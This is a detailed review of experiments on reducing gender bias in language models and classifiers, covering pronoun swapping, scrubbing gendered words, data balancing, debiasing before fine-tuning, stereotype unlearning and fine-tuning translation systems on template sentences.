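Simple edits to training data can narrow a gender gap more than elaborate rewriting does. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapping pronouns cut the difference in accuracy between men and women on a classification task from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points, while rewrites guided by a language model cut it only to 1.9.

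### The first results, from 2018

Both 2018 teams worked on coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person. Pronoun resolution is one part of it. The teams trained their systems on OntoNotes, a collection of documents with the correct links marked. Over 80% of the people and other entities that OntoNotes refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The systems were small neural networks that newer models have since replaced, so their figures are now of historical interest.

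Three changes together reduced the F1 difference on the harder WinoBias sentences from 26.6 to 1.1 points. Replacing names alone reduced it to 21.3. Adding gender-swapped copies then reduced it to 5.9, while adding debiased word representations instead of the copies reduced it to 7.9. The difference was no longer significant only when all three changes were combined. F1 on ordinary documents fell from 67.7 to 66.3, and nearly all of that loss came from replacing the names.

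Lu and colleagues looked at the score that a system gives to each possible link. For sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late", they calculated

bias for an occupation = average of (score with "he" − score with "she")

and then averaged the absolute values over all occupations. In the neural system that Zhao and colleagues also used, swapped copies lowered this bias from 3.00 to 1.03, a relative reduction of 66%. In a second system it fell from 2.95 to 0.93, or 68%. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed in either.

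However, the team made the test pairs with much the same word swap they used for the training copies, so they expected swapping to do well. In a small language model, plain swapping cut the measured bias by 85%, while the more careful version, which respects names and grammar, cut it by 46%. Plain swapping may owe part of its lead to matching the test exactly.

One combination in the second system reversed the bias. When the team used swapped copies and also debiased the word representations before and after training, the absolute score was 2.89, 2% below the original, but the signed average went from +2.74 to −2.89. The system had favoured "he" and now favoured "she" about as strongly. Its F1 on ordinary text was also 3.2 points lower.

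### Deleting the clues

Scrubbing removes first names, pronouns and words such as "wife" or "Mr" from the training text, or replaces them with a blank, to keep the model from learning from gender. Other words still reveal gender, and Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, suggest that pretraining makes this problem worse. A model that has learned to fill in missing pronouns from context has also learned which words tend to go with "she". This would explain why Steed and colleagues found that scrubbing worked much better on a model without pretraining.

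To test the idea, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a model from 2018, on the Bias in Bios biographies. Scrubbing lowered the typical size of the true positive rate gap (the square root of the average squared gap) from 0.145 to 0.103. It lowered the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation, which measures how closely the gaps follow stereotypes, from 0.818 to 0.720. When they also masked words that often occur near "he" or "she", the typical gap fell to 0.088, but the correlation did not improve further and accuracy dropped from 85.9% to 84.4%.

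Newer models also pick up these clues. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used nine models to turn the biographies in synthetic CVs into numbers, then trained classifiers to predict gender from those numbers. The classifiers were right 97% to 99.5% of the time on the original biographies and 74.5% to 80.2% on scrubbed ones, where guessing would give 50%. The larger of two OpenAI models gave the highest figure after scrubbing. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) reports a similar result for German résumés written by language models. In those from ChatGPT, even the neutral "Fachmann/-frau" ("specialist", in both genders) was a sign that the résumé was a man's.

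### Dropping or repeating examples

Balancing the training data leaves gender visible but makes it useless for predicting the answer. Suppose the data contain biographies of 850 male and 150 female software engineers. A developer can drop 700 of the men's biographies, which leaves 150 of each, or repeat the women's until there are 850 of each. The first method discards data, while the second shows the model each woman's biography five or six times, so it may memorise details of those few people.

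Orgad and colleagues compared both kinds of balancing with scrubbing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios with ten random seeds and tested every model on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, in which they replaced the classification layer.

| Training data | Accuracy | Compression | Correlation with share of women | Sum of absolute gaps | Correlation, new layer | Sum of gaps, new layer |
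|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 4.12 | 0.76 | 2.39 | 0.78 | 2.48 |
| Examples repeated | 85.2% | 8.52 | 0.73 | 2.15 | 0.81 | 2.59 |
| Examples dropped | 86.1% | 3.57 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 2.16 |
| Gendered words deleted | 85.1% | 1.70 | 0.70 | 2.02 | 0.71 | 1.99 |

Dropping examples worked best and did not reduce accuracy, but the size of the improvement depends on the score used. The correlation fell by 58%, while the sum of the gaps fell by only a third, from an average of about 8.5 percentage points per occupation to 5.7. Repeating examples did little, perhaps because training repeatedly on the same few biographies leads the model to link gender with occupation.

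The researchers also examined why scrubbing had less effect than dropping examples. After scrubbing, a probe could still identify gender from the model's representations 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. Even among nurses, wording differed by gender, with "midwife" indicating a woman and "emergency" and "forces" indicating a man. Such words still predict both gender and occupation after scrubbing. In balanced data, they may still reveal gender, but gender no longer predicts occupation.

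### Swapped copies with RoBERTa

For their second task, Orgad and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based coreference system on OntoNotes and tested it on WinoBias. Without debiasing, the F1 difference between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 6.63 points. The difference for the 2018 system averaged about 20 points across WinoBias's two sentence types, so the RoBERTa system showed much less bias even before any change to its training data.

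Adding gender-swapped copies cut the difference by 65%, to 2.30. The standard deviation across the ten seeds was about 1 point before and 0.5 after, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. F1 on ordinary documents rose slightly, from 76.4 to 77.2. Replacing names without swapping genders did not help (7.26), and doing both (2.42) was no better than swapping genders alone.

### Retraining the last layer

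A lower bias score on the task could come from a change in the language model's representations or only from a change in the classification layer on top. To find out which, Orgad and colleagues froze the parameters of each fine-tuned language model and trained a new classification layer on the original data. They did the same with the model trained without debiasing, for a fair comparison.

For the model trained on fewer biographies, the correlation rose from 0.32 back to 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the untreated model, so most of the improvement was lost. In coreference, the F1 difference for the model trained with swapped copies rose from 2.30 to 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the untreated model, so more than half of the improvement remained. Even more remained when the training data had both swapped copies and replaced names, with a difference of 2.86.

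The researchers call debiasing "superficial" when the task scores improve but the representations stay biased. In another experiment, they trained only the classification layer on top of the pretrained RoBERTa. The correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with the balanced set made by dropping examples. Because RoBERTa itself stayed the same, the whole improvement came from the classification layer.

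Before any retraining, the compression score, which measures how easily a probe can extract gender, indicated where bias would return. Dropping examples had barely changed the score, and most of the bias came back after retraining. Scrubbing had lowered compression the most, and the sum of the gaps stayed at about 2.0 with the new layer. Repeating examples had doubled compression, and that model had the largest gaps with a new layer. In coreference, swapped copies lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50. Replacing names alone raised it to 2.07, and after retraining that model had an F1 difference of 7.42, worse than the untreated model.

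The probe did not predict every score. After examples were dropped and the model was retrained, its gaps in false positive rates summed to 0.081, compared with 0.073 for the untreated model, although its compression was no higher. Across all the biography models, compression explained about 5% of the variation in the summed true positive rate gaps before retraining and 45% afterwards. A probe is therefore better for detecting bias that could return after retraining than for measuring bias in a finished classifier's current predictions.

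Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the same kind of probe on BERT and RoBERTa. They found that ordinary fine-tuning on the biographies made gender much harder to extract, especially from the final layers. They infer that much of the remaining bias may lie in the classification layer. This agrees with the frozen RoBERTa experiment, although they did not retrain the classification layer themselves.

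### When superficial debiasing matters

If a company uses the classifier exactly as the researchers tested it, each decision comes from the language model and the classification layer together. The gap on the test is then the best guide to how the system treats applicants like those in the test. A probe could still find information about gender inside the model, but this makes no difference to those applicants.

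The gender information left in the language model matters if someone changes the system later. The company might update the classification layer with its own hiring records, in which most engineers are men. Or another developer might download the language model because it is "debiased" and train a new layer on it for a different task. In both cases the layer can start using the gender information again. The retraining test was demanding because it used the original imbalanced data. A developer who also balances the new data can expect a better result, since balanced data produced a low correlation even on a RoBERTa model that had not been debiased.

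### Larger generative models

The version of RoBERTa in these experiments has only about 120 million parameters. Orgad and colleagues repeated the biography experiments with DeBERTa, a similar model, and saw the same trends. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the last-layer test on a large generative model. Such a model can answer in words without a separate classification layer, so the closest equivalent would be to fine-tune it again on ordinary data and see whether the gap returns.

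Some recent papers also use the biographies to study other questions. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 to name the occupation, so there is no task training data to change. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B but deliberately adds biased generated text to study how the bias spreads.

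Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the closest recent experiment in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They gave the generative model Mistral 7B short descriptions of people in photographs and asked which of 26 emotions each person was probably feeling. They then fine-tuned it on 100 descriptions and their gender-swapped copies, using the same emotions as the correct answer for both. On 1,000 other descriptions, the number of emotions that the model assigned to women and men at significantly different rates fell from one to none. Adding a pair of matched examples to the prompt instead of fine-tuning raised the number to five.

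This is weak evidence that swapping reduces bias in larger models. With 26 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so there may have been no bias to remove. Fine-tuning also nearly doubled the number of emotions the model listed. Without a model fine-tuned on the same descriptions but not on swapped copies, there is no way to tell whether the swaps or the extra training made the difference.

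### Cause and reach

The RoBERTa experiments compare treated and untreated models that began with the same pretrained parameters and went through the same procedure, so a consistent difference over ten seeds must come from the change in the data. Gender balance may not be the only cause, because swapping also adds training examples and dropping removes them. Duplicating examples without swapping them, or dropping the same number at random, would separate the effect of gender balance from that of dataset size.

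The result applies to the task in the experiment and may not carry over to others. A model that recognises male and female surgeons more equally after training on balanced biographies may be no fairer when it translates or ranks loan applications, because those tasks use other text and other layers. The last-layer test changed less than a new task would, since it kept the same task, biographies and language model, yet most of the drop in correlation disappeared. To find out whether a reduction carries over to a new task, researchers have to fine-tune the debiased model on that task and measure the bias again.

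## Experiments that reduce bias before task training

Some researchers debias a pretrained model before fine-tuning it on an ordinary task dataset. They then compare its gender gap with that of an untreated model fine-tuned on the same data.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

This approach depends on the bias transfer hypothesis, the assumption that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into the fine-tuned one. Steed and colleagues also describe a weaker version, in which the pretrained model is only the main source of the harm.

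If the hypothesis is true, reducing bias in the pretrained model should narrow the gap on the task. If the gap stays the same, fine-tuning may have replaced the model's associations with those in the task data, in which case even perfect debiasing beforehand would achieve little. Alternatively, the debiasing may have lowered an intrinsic score without removing the information that the classifier uses, so a better method might still work.

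### Early evidence that debiasing carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reported the most encouraging early result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa twice. In the first round, the model learned one task while a debiasing method limited its use of gender. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without debiasing.

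For gender they used adversarial training. A small extra classifier tries to predict gender from the model's representation of a text, while the language model learns to do its task and to make that prediction fail:

language model's training loss = task error − gender classifier's error

Meanwhile, the gender classifier learns to minimize its own error. As a control, Jin and colleagues trained a model on both datasets without debiasing. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates on the biographies, in percentage points, and the F1 difference on WinoBias, which tests pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pronouns.

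| Training before the final task | Biographies, gap | WinoBias, F1 difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.83 | 8.04 |
| Another dataset, no debiasing | 12.59 | 10.54 |
| Another dataset, with debiasing | 11.99 | 9.27 |
| None, but debiasing during the final task | 9.61 | not reported |

In the biography test, the first dataset was the other half of the same collection. The gap fell by 1.84 points, or 13%, but 1.24 of those points came from the extra training alone. The remaining 0.60 is hardly more than the standard deviation of 0.5 over three runs. Debiasing during the final task cut the gap by 31%.

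For the pronoun test, Jin and colleagues first trained the model on biographies and then on coreference. Training on biographies increased the bias, and debiasing undid about half of the increase, so the debiased model still had a larger F1 difference than a model that had never seen the biographies. In another experiment, they debiased one model for gender, dialect and mentions of social groups at once. One version reached an F1 difference of 4.93, but in only one run, because the other five runs failed to learn the pronoun task properly.

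The evidence for carry-over is stronger for the other kinds of bias in the study. Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences that contain group terms such as "muslim". Jin and colleagues measured this on 77,000 test sentences built from templates by adding up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 21.5 to 10.0 when they debiased a model on half of a hate speech dataset and then fine-tuned it on the other half. Extra training without debiasing lowered it only to 17.7. With debiasing, a toxicity classifier's accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English rose from 78.8% to 81.2%, and almost none of that rise came from the extra training alone.

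Jin and colleagues also examined why the effect survived in hate speech detection. They measured how much a prediction changed when they removed a group name from a sentence. In the debiased model this influence was small, and so was its gradient, which indicates how strongly the next training steps will change it. Fine-tuning therefore initially did little to make the model rely on group names again. The debiasing method in that experiment penalised the model for relying on a fixed list of words, and they found that it did not work for gender.

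### The influence of the task data

Steed and colleagues came to a much less hopeful conclusion with the same model. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa on biographies without pronouns, they applied SentenceDebias, a method that finds the directions in the representation that separate words such as "he" and "she" and subtracts them:

new representation = old representation − γ × (its part along the gender directions)

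The researchers varied the debiasing strength γ from −50, which adds bias, to 50; the standard value is 1. The intrinsic score fell as intended, but male surgeons kept the same advantage over female surgeons however strongly the researchers debiased the model. Adding random noise to the model's word representations lowered its accuracy from 86.3% to about 80% and also barely changed the gaps.

To find out where the gaps came from, they fitted a regression over all occupations and all versions of the model:

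log(TPR for women / TPR for men) = β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of women in the occupation + adjustments for model and test sentence

A 0.3 fall in the intrinsic score, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% change in the ratio, toward slightly more bias. A 10% increase in the share of women in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio. Intrinsic and downstream bias did correlate in the ordinary pretrained model, at 0.43, but Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to similar stereotypes in the pretraining text and the biographies.

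A regression can't show that changing the share of women would change the gap. When Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies by dropping some from the larger gender in each occupation, the gaps barely moved. This seems to conflict with the result from Orgad and colleagues, who balanced biographies the same way and cut the correlation between gaps and the share of women by more than half. A likely reason is that Orgad and colleagues had left names and pronouns in the text, and balancing stops a classifier from using those clues. Steed and colleagues used biographies with the pronouns removed, so balancing had less to correct. They add that dropping biographies does not change how the remaining ones describe women and men.

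### Bias that returns during fine-tuning

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested a wider range of models: four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. They debiased each model in three ways: by training it further on gender-swapped news text, by removing gender from the representations of words that are not themselves gendered, and by increasing dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which may keep it from learning unwanted associations.

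All three methods lowered bias on three intrinsic measures. Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for three tasks:

- Biographies: the occupation task, scored by the gap in true positive rates.
- Sentence similarity: rate how alike two sentences are. "A nurse is walking" should be as similar to "A man is walking" as to "A woman is walking".
- Inference: decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. "The accountant ate a bagel" does neither to "The woman ate a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral".

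After fine-tuning, the treated models were generally less biased than the untreated ones on sentence similarity, but more biased on biographies and inference. After the researchers removed gender from its representations, one version of BERT improved on every intrinsic measure of bias but got worse on all three tasks.

Kaneko and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT and one RoBERTa model for 5,500 steps and measured bias every 500 steps. Bias rose in both the debiased and the untreated models. They suggest two ways the task data could reintroduce it. The texts may contain stereotypes or mention men more often than women. The labels can also be biased when the text is not. For example, if an annotator marks "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking", the model learns that nurses are women.

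All three datasets contain more masculine words than feminine ones, with ratios of 1.6 to 1 in the similarity data, 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and 2.5 to 1 in the inference data. The number of models whose bias increased follows the same order, but so does dataset size, which is 5,700 examples for similarity, 251,000 for biographies and about 393,000 for inference. Three tasks are too few to tell whether the imbalance or the amount of fine-tuning did more to undo the debiasing.

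### Removing gender or hiding it

If a debiasing method only hides gender from the intrinsic measure, the model has little to relearn during fine-tuning. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden gender information by training a probe to distinguish the representations of words like "she" and "woman" from those of words like "he" and "man". They then applied the probe to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences without any gendered words. If debiasing had removed the stereotype, the probe should have predicted the stereotypical gender only half the time.

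In ALBERT-large, the probe was almost as accurate after SentenceDebias as before, but much less confident. The method weakened the signal without erasing it, so a later classifier could still use it.

Tokpo and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-large and ALBERT-large on the biographies and on a dataset of toxic comments, with and without debiasing them first. None of the three debiasing methods significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates by itself. Deleting or swapping the gendered words in the task data did narrow it. The gaps were smallest when they used gender-swapped text in both pretraining and the task data.

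SentenceDebias did, however, significantly improve another measure. Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in each test biography and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The probabilities changed less after SentenceDebias, which subtracts the gender directions from the representation of the whole text. This probably makes the model less sensitive to "she" and "he" but leaves the other differences between women's and men's biographies in place, which would explain why the gap in true positive rates did not also improve.

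The study also casts doubt on the intrinsic score that Steed and colleagues used, which compares the probabilities the model gives "she" and "he" next to an occupation. SentenceDebias changes only the model's final output, not its inner layers. It therefore neutralises the words "she" and "he" themselves, so the score falls even if the model still associates surgeons with men. Steed and colleagues may have removed less bias than their score suggests. Their main finding doesn't depend on this method, though, because Tokpo and colleagues found that the gap also remained with two methods that do change the inner layers.

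Tokpo and colleagues found that intrinsic measures can also contradict each other. One method, which makes occupations independent of gendered words in the model's representations, improved BERT-large's score on a test of word associations but worsened its score on a test of word probabilities. SentenceDebias had the opposite effect on both scores.

### Why the early results differ

The early studies of gender bias differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Jin and colleagues found only a small benefit over ordinary fine-tuning on biographies and none on pronouns. They used six datasets, and the two about gender gave the weakest support for their positive conclusion. Kaneko and colleagues wrongly object that this conclusion came from only two datasets, both about gender.

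Whether the reduction lasts through fine-tuning probably depends on the kind of bias. A classifier can learn to ignore a short list of group names and still detect hate speech. In a biography, many of the words that reveal gender also help to identify the occupation, so during fine-tuning the model can improve at the task by using them again.

The match between the two rounds of training matters too. Jin and colleagues got the better of their two gender results when both rounds used biographies. The other teams debiased the general model with news text, encyclopedia text or lists of words, which had little to do with identifying whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. The amount of fine-tuning may also matter, since the benefit lasted best on the smallest task dataset. Prompting is a separate case, in which Sivakumar and colleagues found strong transfer.

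All of these experiments used BERT, ALBERT or RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019 that developers have since replaced with much larger ones for most purposes.

### Unlearning a stereotype about money

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, which they revised in 2026 and retitled *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They used three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). These models are no longer current, but they generate text and are many times larger than RoBERTa.

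The debiasing method fine-tunes all of a model's parameters on questions about wealth and poverty, such as "Who are wealthy?". Each question has a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical answer, here "men" and "women". Training lowers a weighted sum of four terms:

unlearning = average of log P(stereotypical answer)

learning = −average of log P(anti-stereotypical answer)

gap = average of [P(stereotypical answer) − P(anti-stereotypical answer)]²

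preservation = average KL divergence between the original model's answers and the new model's

total loss = λ₁ × unlearning + λ₂ × learning + λ₃ × gap + λ₄ × preservation

The unlearning term makes the stereotypical answer less probable, and the learning term makes the other answer more probable. Together they can make the model favour the other answer too strongly, which the gap term prevents by penalising a preference in either direction. To keep the model's general behaviour stable, the researchers calculated KL divergence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

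For Llama, the gap between the two answers on questions about poverty fell from 0.560 to 0.059, a reduction of 89%. Used alone, none of the four terms reduced it below 0.22. An older unlearning method without the gap term reduced it to 0.390. The gap term was less useful for Gemma, where the learning term alone produced a gap of 0.074, slightly smaller than the 0.092 from the full method. The weights λ differed between models, and the researchers chose the ones that most reduced the intrinsic gap on a separate set of questions.

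Much of the improvement was specific to questions like those in training. Llama's gap fell by 31% on CrowS-Pairs, from 0.616 to 0.427, and by 38% on the BBQ questions. Phi-3's gap fell by only 5% and 10%, respectively.

The effect on questions about wealth was also mixed. Gemma originally gave "women" and similar answers, which go against the stereotype, a probability of 0.620. After unlearning, it gave the stereotypical answers a probability of 0.575. The gap between the two kinds of answer shrank from 0.240 to 0.150, but the model now favoured the stereotypical ones.

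### From stereotypes to decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned each model, with and without unlearning, on three datasets of personal records. The employment data cover 22,835 people in Utah, and the model predicts whether each one has a job. The income data cover 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each one earns more than $50,000. German Credit covers 1,000 people, whom the model classifies as good or bad credit risks. The table shows the demographic parity difference on each task before and after unlearning, next to the intrinsic gap on questions about poverty.

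| Model | Intrinsic gap | Employment | Income | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The intrinsic gap fell by 85% to 93%, but the parity difference on employment and income fell by 2% to 17%. On the income question, Llama still answered yes about 30 percentage points more often for men than for women.

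The German Credit figures moved much more, but in different directions. Phi-3's parity difference halved, while Llama's more than doubled and its equalized odds difference rose from 0.130 to 0.240. Small samples could produce swings of this size. If a test set contained 60 women, changing four answers would move the rate for women by almost 7 points, about as much as Llama's parity difference rose. The classifiers also weren't good at the task. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good risks, so always answering "good" would be more accurate than Llama, which was right 67% of the time.

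Across three models, three datasets and three fairness scores, unlearning improved 23 of 27 comparisons. The scores were demographic parity difference, equalized odds difference (here the sum of the two error gaps) and accuracy parity, the difference in accuracy between men and women. Each of the first two improved in eight of nine cases. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, the chance of at least eight improvements in nine would be

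(9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.0195

which matches the p-value of 0.019 that Arzaghi and colleagues report. Accuracy parity improved in seven of nine cases, and its p-value of 0.089 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. This test counts only the direction of each change, so a fall of 0.002 counts as much as one of 0.068. It also treats the nine cases as independent, though they come from only three models and three datasets.

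The improvements are therefore consistent in direction but mostly small, and the set-up makes small differences hard to trust. Each figure is an average over three random splits of the data into training and test sets. The researchers saved several versions of each classifier during training and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test set. Researchers normally make this choice on separate data, because using the test set inflates the accuracy figures. Treated and untreated models went through the same selection, so it doesn't clearly favour either. But fairness scores can vary between saved versions, and this variation could easily account for a difference of 0.005.

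A lower parity difference also does not clearly mean fairer predictions on these records. In the employment data, 51% of the men and 41% of the women had jobs. A classifier that labelled everyone correctly would have a parity difference of 0.10, about twice what Llama had before unlearning.

This test was easier in one way than the earlier ones by Steed and colleagues and by Kaneko and colleagues, which let fine-tuning change the language model itself. Arzaghi and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the existing parameters as they are and trains a small set of added ones. They chose it partly because full fine-tuning might interfere with the unlearning. A developer who fine-tunes the whole model could lose more of the benefit of unlearning.

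### The headline percentages

The abstract of the first version, from 2025, reports that unlearning reduced intrinsic bias by up to 94.9% and improved demographic parity by up to 82%. The 94.9% figure is for Phi-3, whose gap is listed as falling from 0.565 to 0.029. But the same table gives probabilities of 0.709 and 0.291 for the two answers, which differ by 0.418. The revised paper lists the starting gap as 0.418, which makes the reduction 93%.

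The 82% reduction needs a larger qualification, because it comes from a separate classifier rather than a fine-tuned language model, and from unlearning combined with another method. Arzaghi and colleagues also tested a set-up in which Llama only turned each record into numbers and a simple statistical classifier made the decision. Adding gender-swapped copies of the employment records gave a parity difference of 0.080, and combining the swapped records with unlearning lowered it to 0.014, a reduction of 82%. Unlearning alone lowered it from 0.084 to 0.071, or 15%.

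In this set-up, the combination was about as effective with the other two models, whose parity differences ended at 0.014 and 0.016. Most of the advantage disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned the models as classifiers. With the combination, the parity difference was then 0.050 for Llama (0.051 without any debiasing), 0.039 for Gemma (0.047) and 0.074 for Phi-3 (0.075). This fits the earlier finding that training on the task can undo the effect of debiasing. In the revision, Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between intrinsic scores and fairness on the task.

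### The cost in accuracy

A developer also needs to know whether debiasing makes the model worse at its tasks. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019. Four of the methods were tested on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and caused little loss of accuracy after fine-tuning. The fifth steers text generation without changing the model's parameters, so it could not affect these tasks.

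The models got worse at predicting ordinary text, which makes lower intrinsic bias scores hard to interpret. On StereoSet, a model that predicts text less well chooses more randomly between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so its score moves towards the ideal of 50% even if it is no less biased.

Some methods did not lower the intrinsic scores. Training GPT-2 on gender-swapped text raised its StereoSet score for gender from 62.7% to 64.0%, while SentenceDebias lowered it to 56.1%. For BERT, training on the swapped text lowered the score by less than one point.

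Fine-tuning may explain why a debiased model can lose some of its language ability and still do well on tasks. Adjusting the parameters to the task can repair damage caused by debiasing. It can also bring back the bias, so high accuracy after fine-tuning does not show that the debiasing has lasted.

In 2023, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki replied that the usual test sets contain too few gendered words to reveal the damage from debiasing. If 5% of the test sentences mention a woman or a man, and debiasing lowers accuracy on those sentences by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point, which a reader could take for noise. To detect the damage, researchers have to measure accuracy separately on sentences with gendered words, because debiasing is meant to affect those sentences.

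The measured effect of unlearning on performance varied by task and model. Arzaghi and colleagues report almost no change in how well the models predict ordinary text, and accuracy on the employment and income tasks stayed level or rose slightly. On German Credit, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7% for Gemma and from 68.0% to 65.5% for Phi-3, but rose by a percentage point for Llama. None of these accuracy changes was statistically significant overall.

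Some papers treat a lower intrinsic score and stable task accuracy as sufficient evidence that debiasing worked. Examples are the 2023 paper on Gender-tuning, a fine-tuning method, and the 2025 MALoR study. Neither the score nor the accuracy measures downstream bias. A classifier could pass both checks and still recognise male surgeons more often than female ones, as RoBERTa did after Steed and colleagues lowered its intrinsic score.

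## Experiments that fine-tune on purpose-written or generated examples

A developer can also fine-tune a finished model on a small set of examples that treat women and men alike. People can write these examples from a template, or a language model can generate them. A few hundred may be enough to change the model's behaviour. The difficulty is showing that the model has become less biased, and not just better at sentences like the ones in the set.

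### Translation with 388 extra sentences

Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned translation systems on template sentences in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020). They had first trained three systems to translate from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, using 17.5 million, 10 million and 185,000 sentence pairs respectively. They then filled in the template "The [profession] finished [his/her] work" for 194 professions, once with each pronoun, and translated the 388 sentences into each language. Fine-tuning the systems on these examples took minutes.

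The test was WinoMT, which measures whether a translation gives the right gender to the person a pronoun refers to. Its sentences mention two people, while the template sentences mention one, but many professions occur in both. To see whether fine-tuning made translations of ordinary text worse, Saunders and Byrne also calculated BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely those translations match human ones. Each cell below gives WinoMT accuracy, then BLEU.

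| Version | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, trained for longer | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| 388 sentences, penalty on changes | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
| Old translation with new gender forms | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |
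| 388 sentences, no professions from WinoMT | 71.2% / 40.6 | 64.1% / 26.5 | 56.5% / 23.1 |

Accuracy rose by 14 to 19 points even when the researchers stopped training early. Longer training raised it further but lowered the German system's BLEU score by 6.2 points. When a model gets worse at its original task while learning a new one, this is called catastrophic forgetting.

Saunders and Byrne limited the loss in two ways. One was elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for ordinary translation:

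training loss = error on the new sentences + λ × sum of F × (new parameter − old parameter)²

Here F estimates how much ordinary translation depends on each parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In German, the penalty reduced the BLEU loss from 1.9 points to 0.5 and kept 14.1 points of the 18.2-point accuracy gain.

The other way was to keep the original system's translation and change only its gender forms. A program lists every version of the translation with different gender forms, such as "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin" for "the doctor", and the fine-tuned model picks the most probable version. With the model trained for longer, this kept most of the accuracy and lost at most 0.2 BLEU points. The method also works on other companies' translators because it needs only their output. Microsoft's accuracy into German rose from 74.1% to 82.0%, and its stereotype difference fell from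 30.2 to 4.0.

The steady BLEU score shows that fine-tuning did not make the rest of the translation worse. It is weak evidence about how well the model translates gender in ordinary text, because only 11% to 12% of the training sentences contained a gendered English word such as "he" or "woman", and a wrong gender often changes only a word or two.

The template sentences worked much better than swapping genders in real text. When Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned the systems on real sentences and their gender-swapped copies, accuracy reached only 64.0% in German and 52.8% in Spanish, and fell to 48.3% in Hebrew. Fine-tuning on the real sentences alone gave 60.7%, 53.0% and 53.6%, so adding the copies helped only in German. One likely reason is that the translations of the swapped sentences came from the original, biased systems.

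### One pronoun, two people

The last row of the table comes from a check for memorised vocabulary. Saunders and Byrne removed every profession that occurs in WinoMT and replaced them with sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still rose by 11.1 points in German, 14.5 in Spanish and 5.2 in Hebrew. These gains were between about a third and three quarters of those from the full set, so the systems had learned something that carried over to new professions.

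Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, found that a system can score well on WinoMT without working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the WinoMT sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," "she" is the developer, and the designer's gender is unspecified. WinoMT checks only the developer's gender, so a system that makes everyone in the sentence female whenever "she" appears gets full marks.

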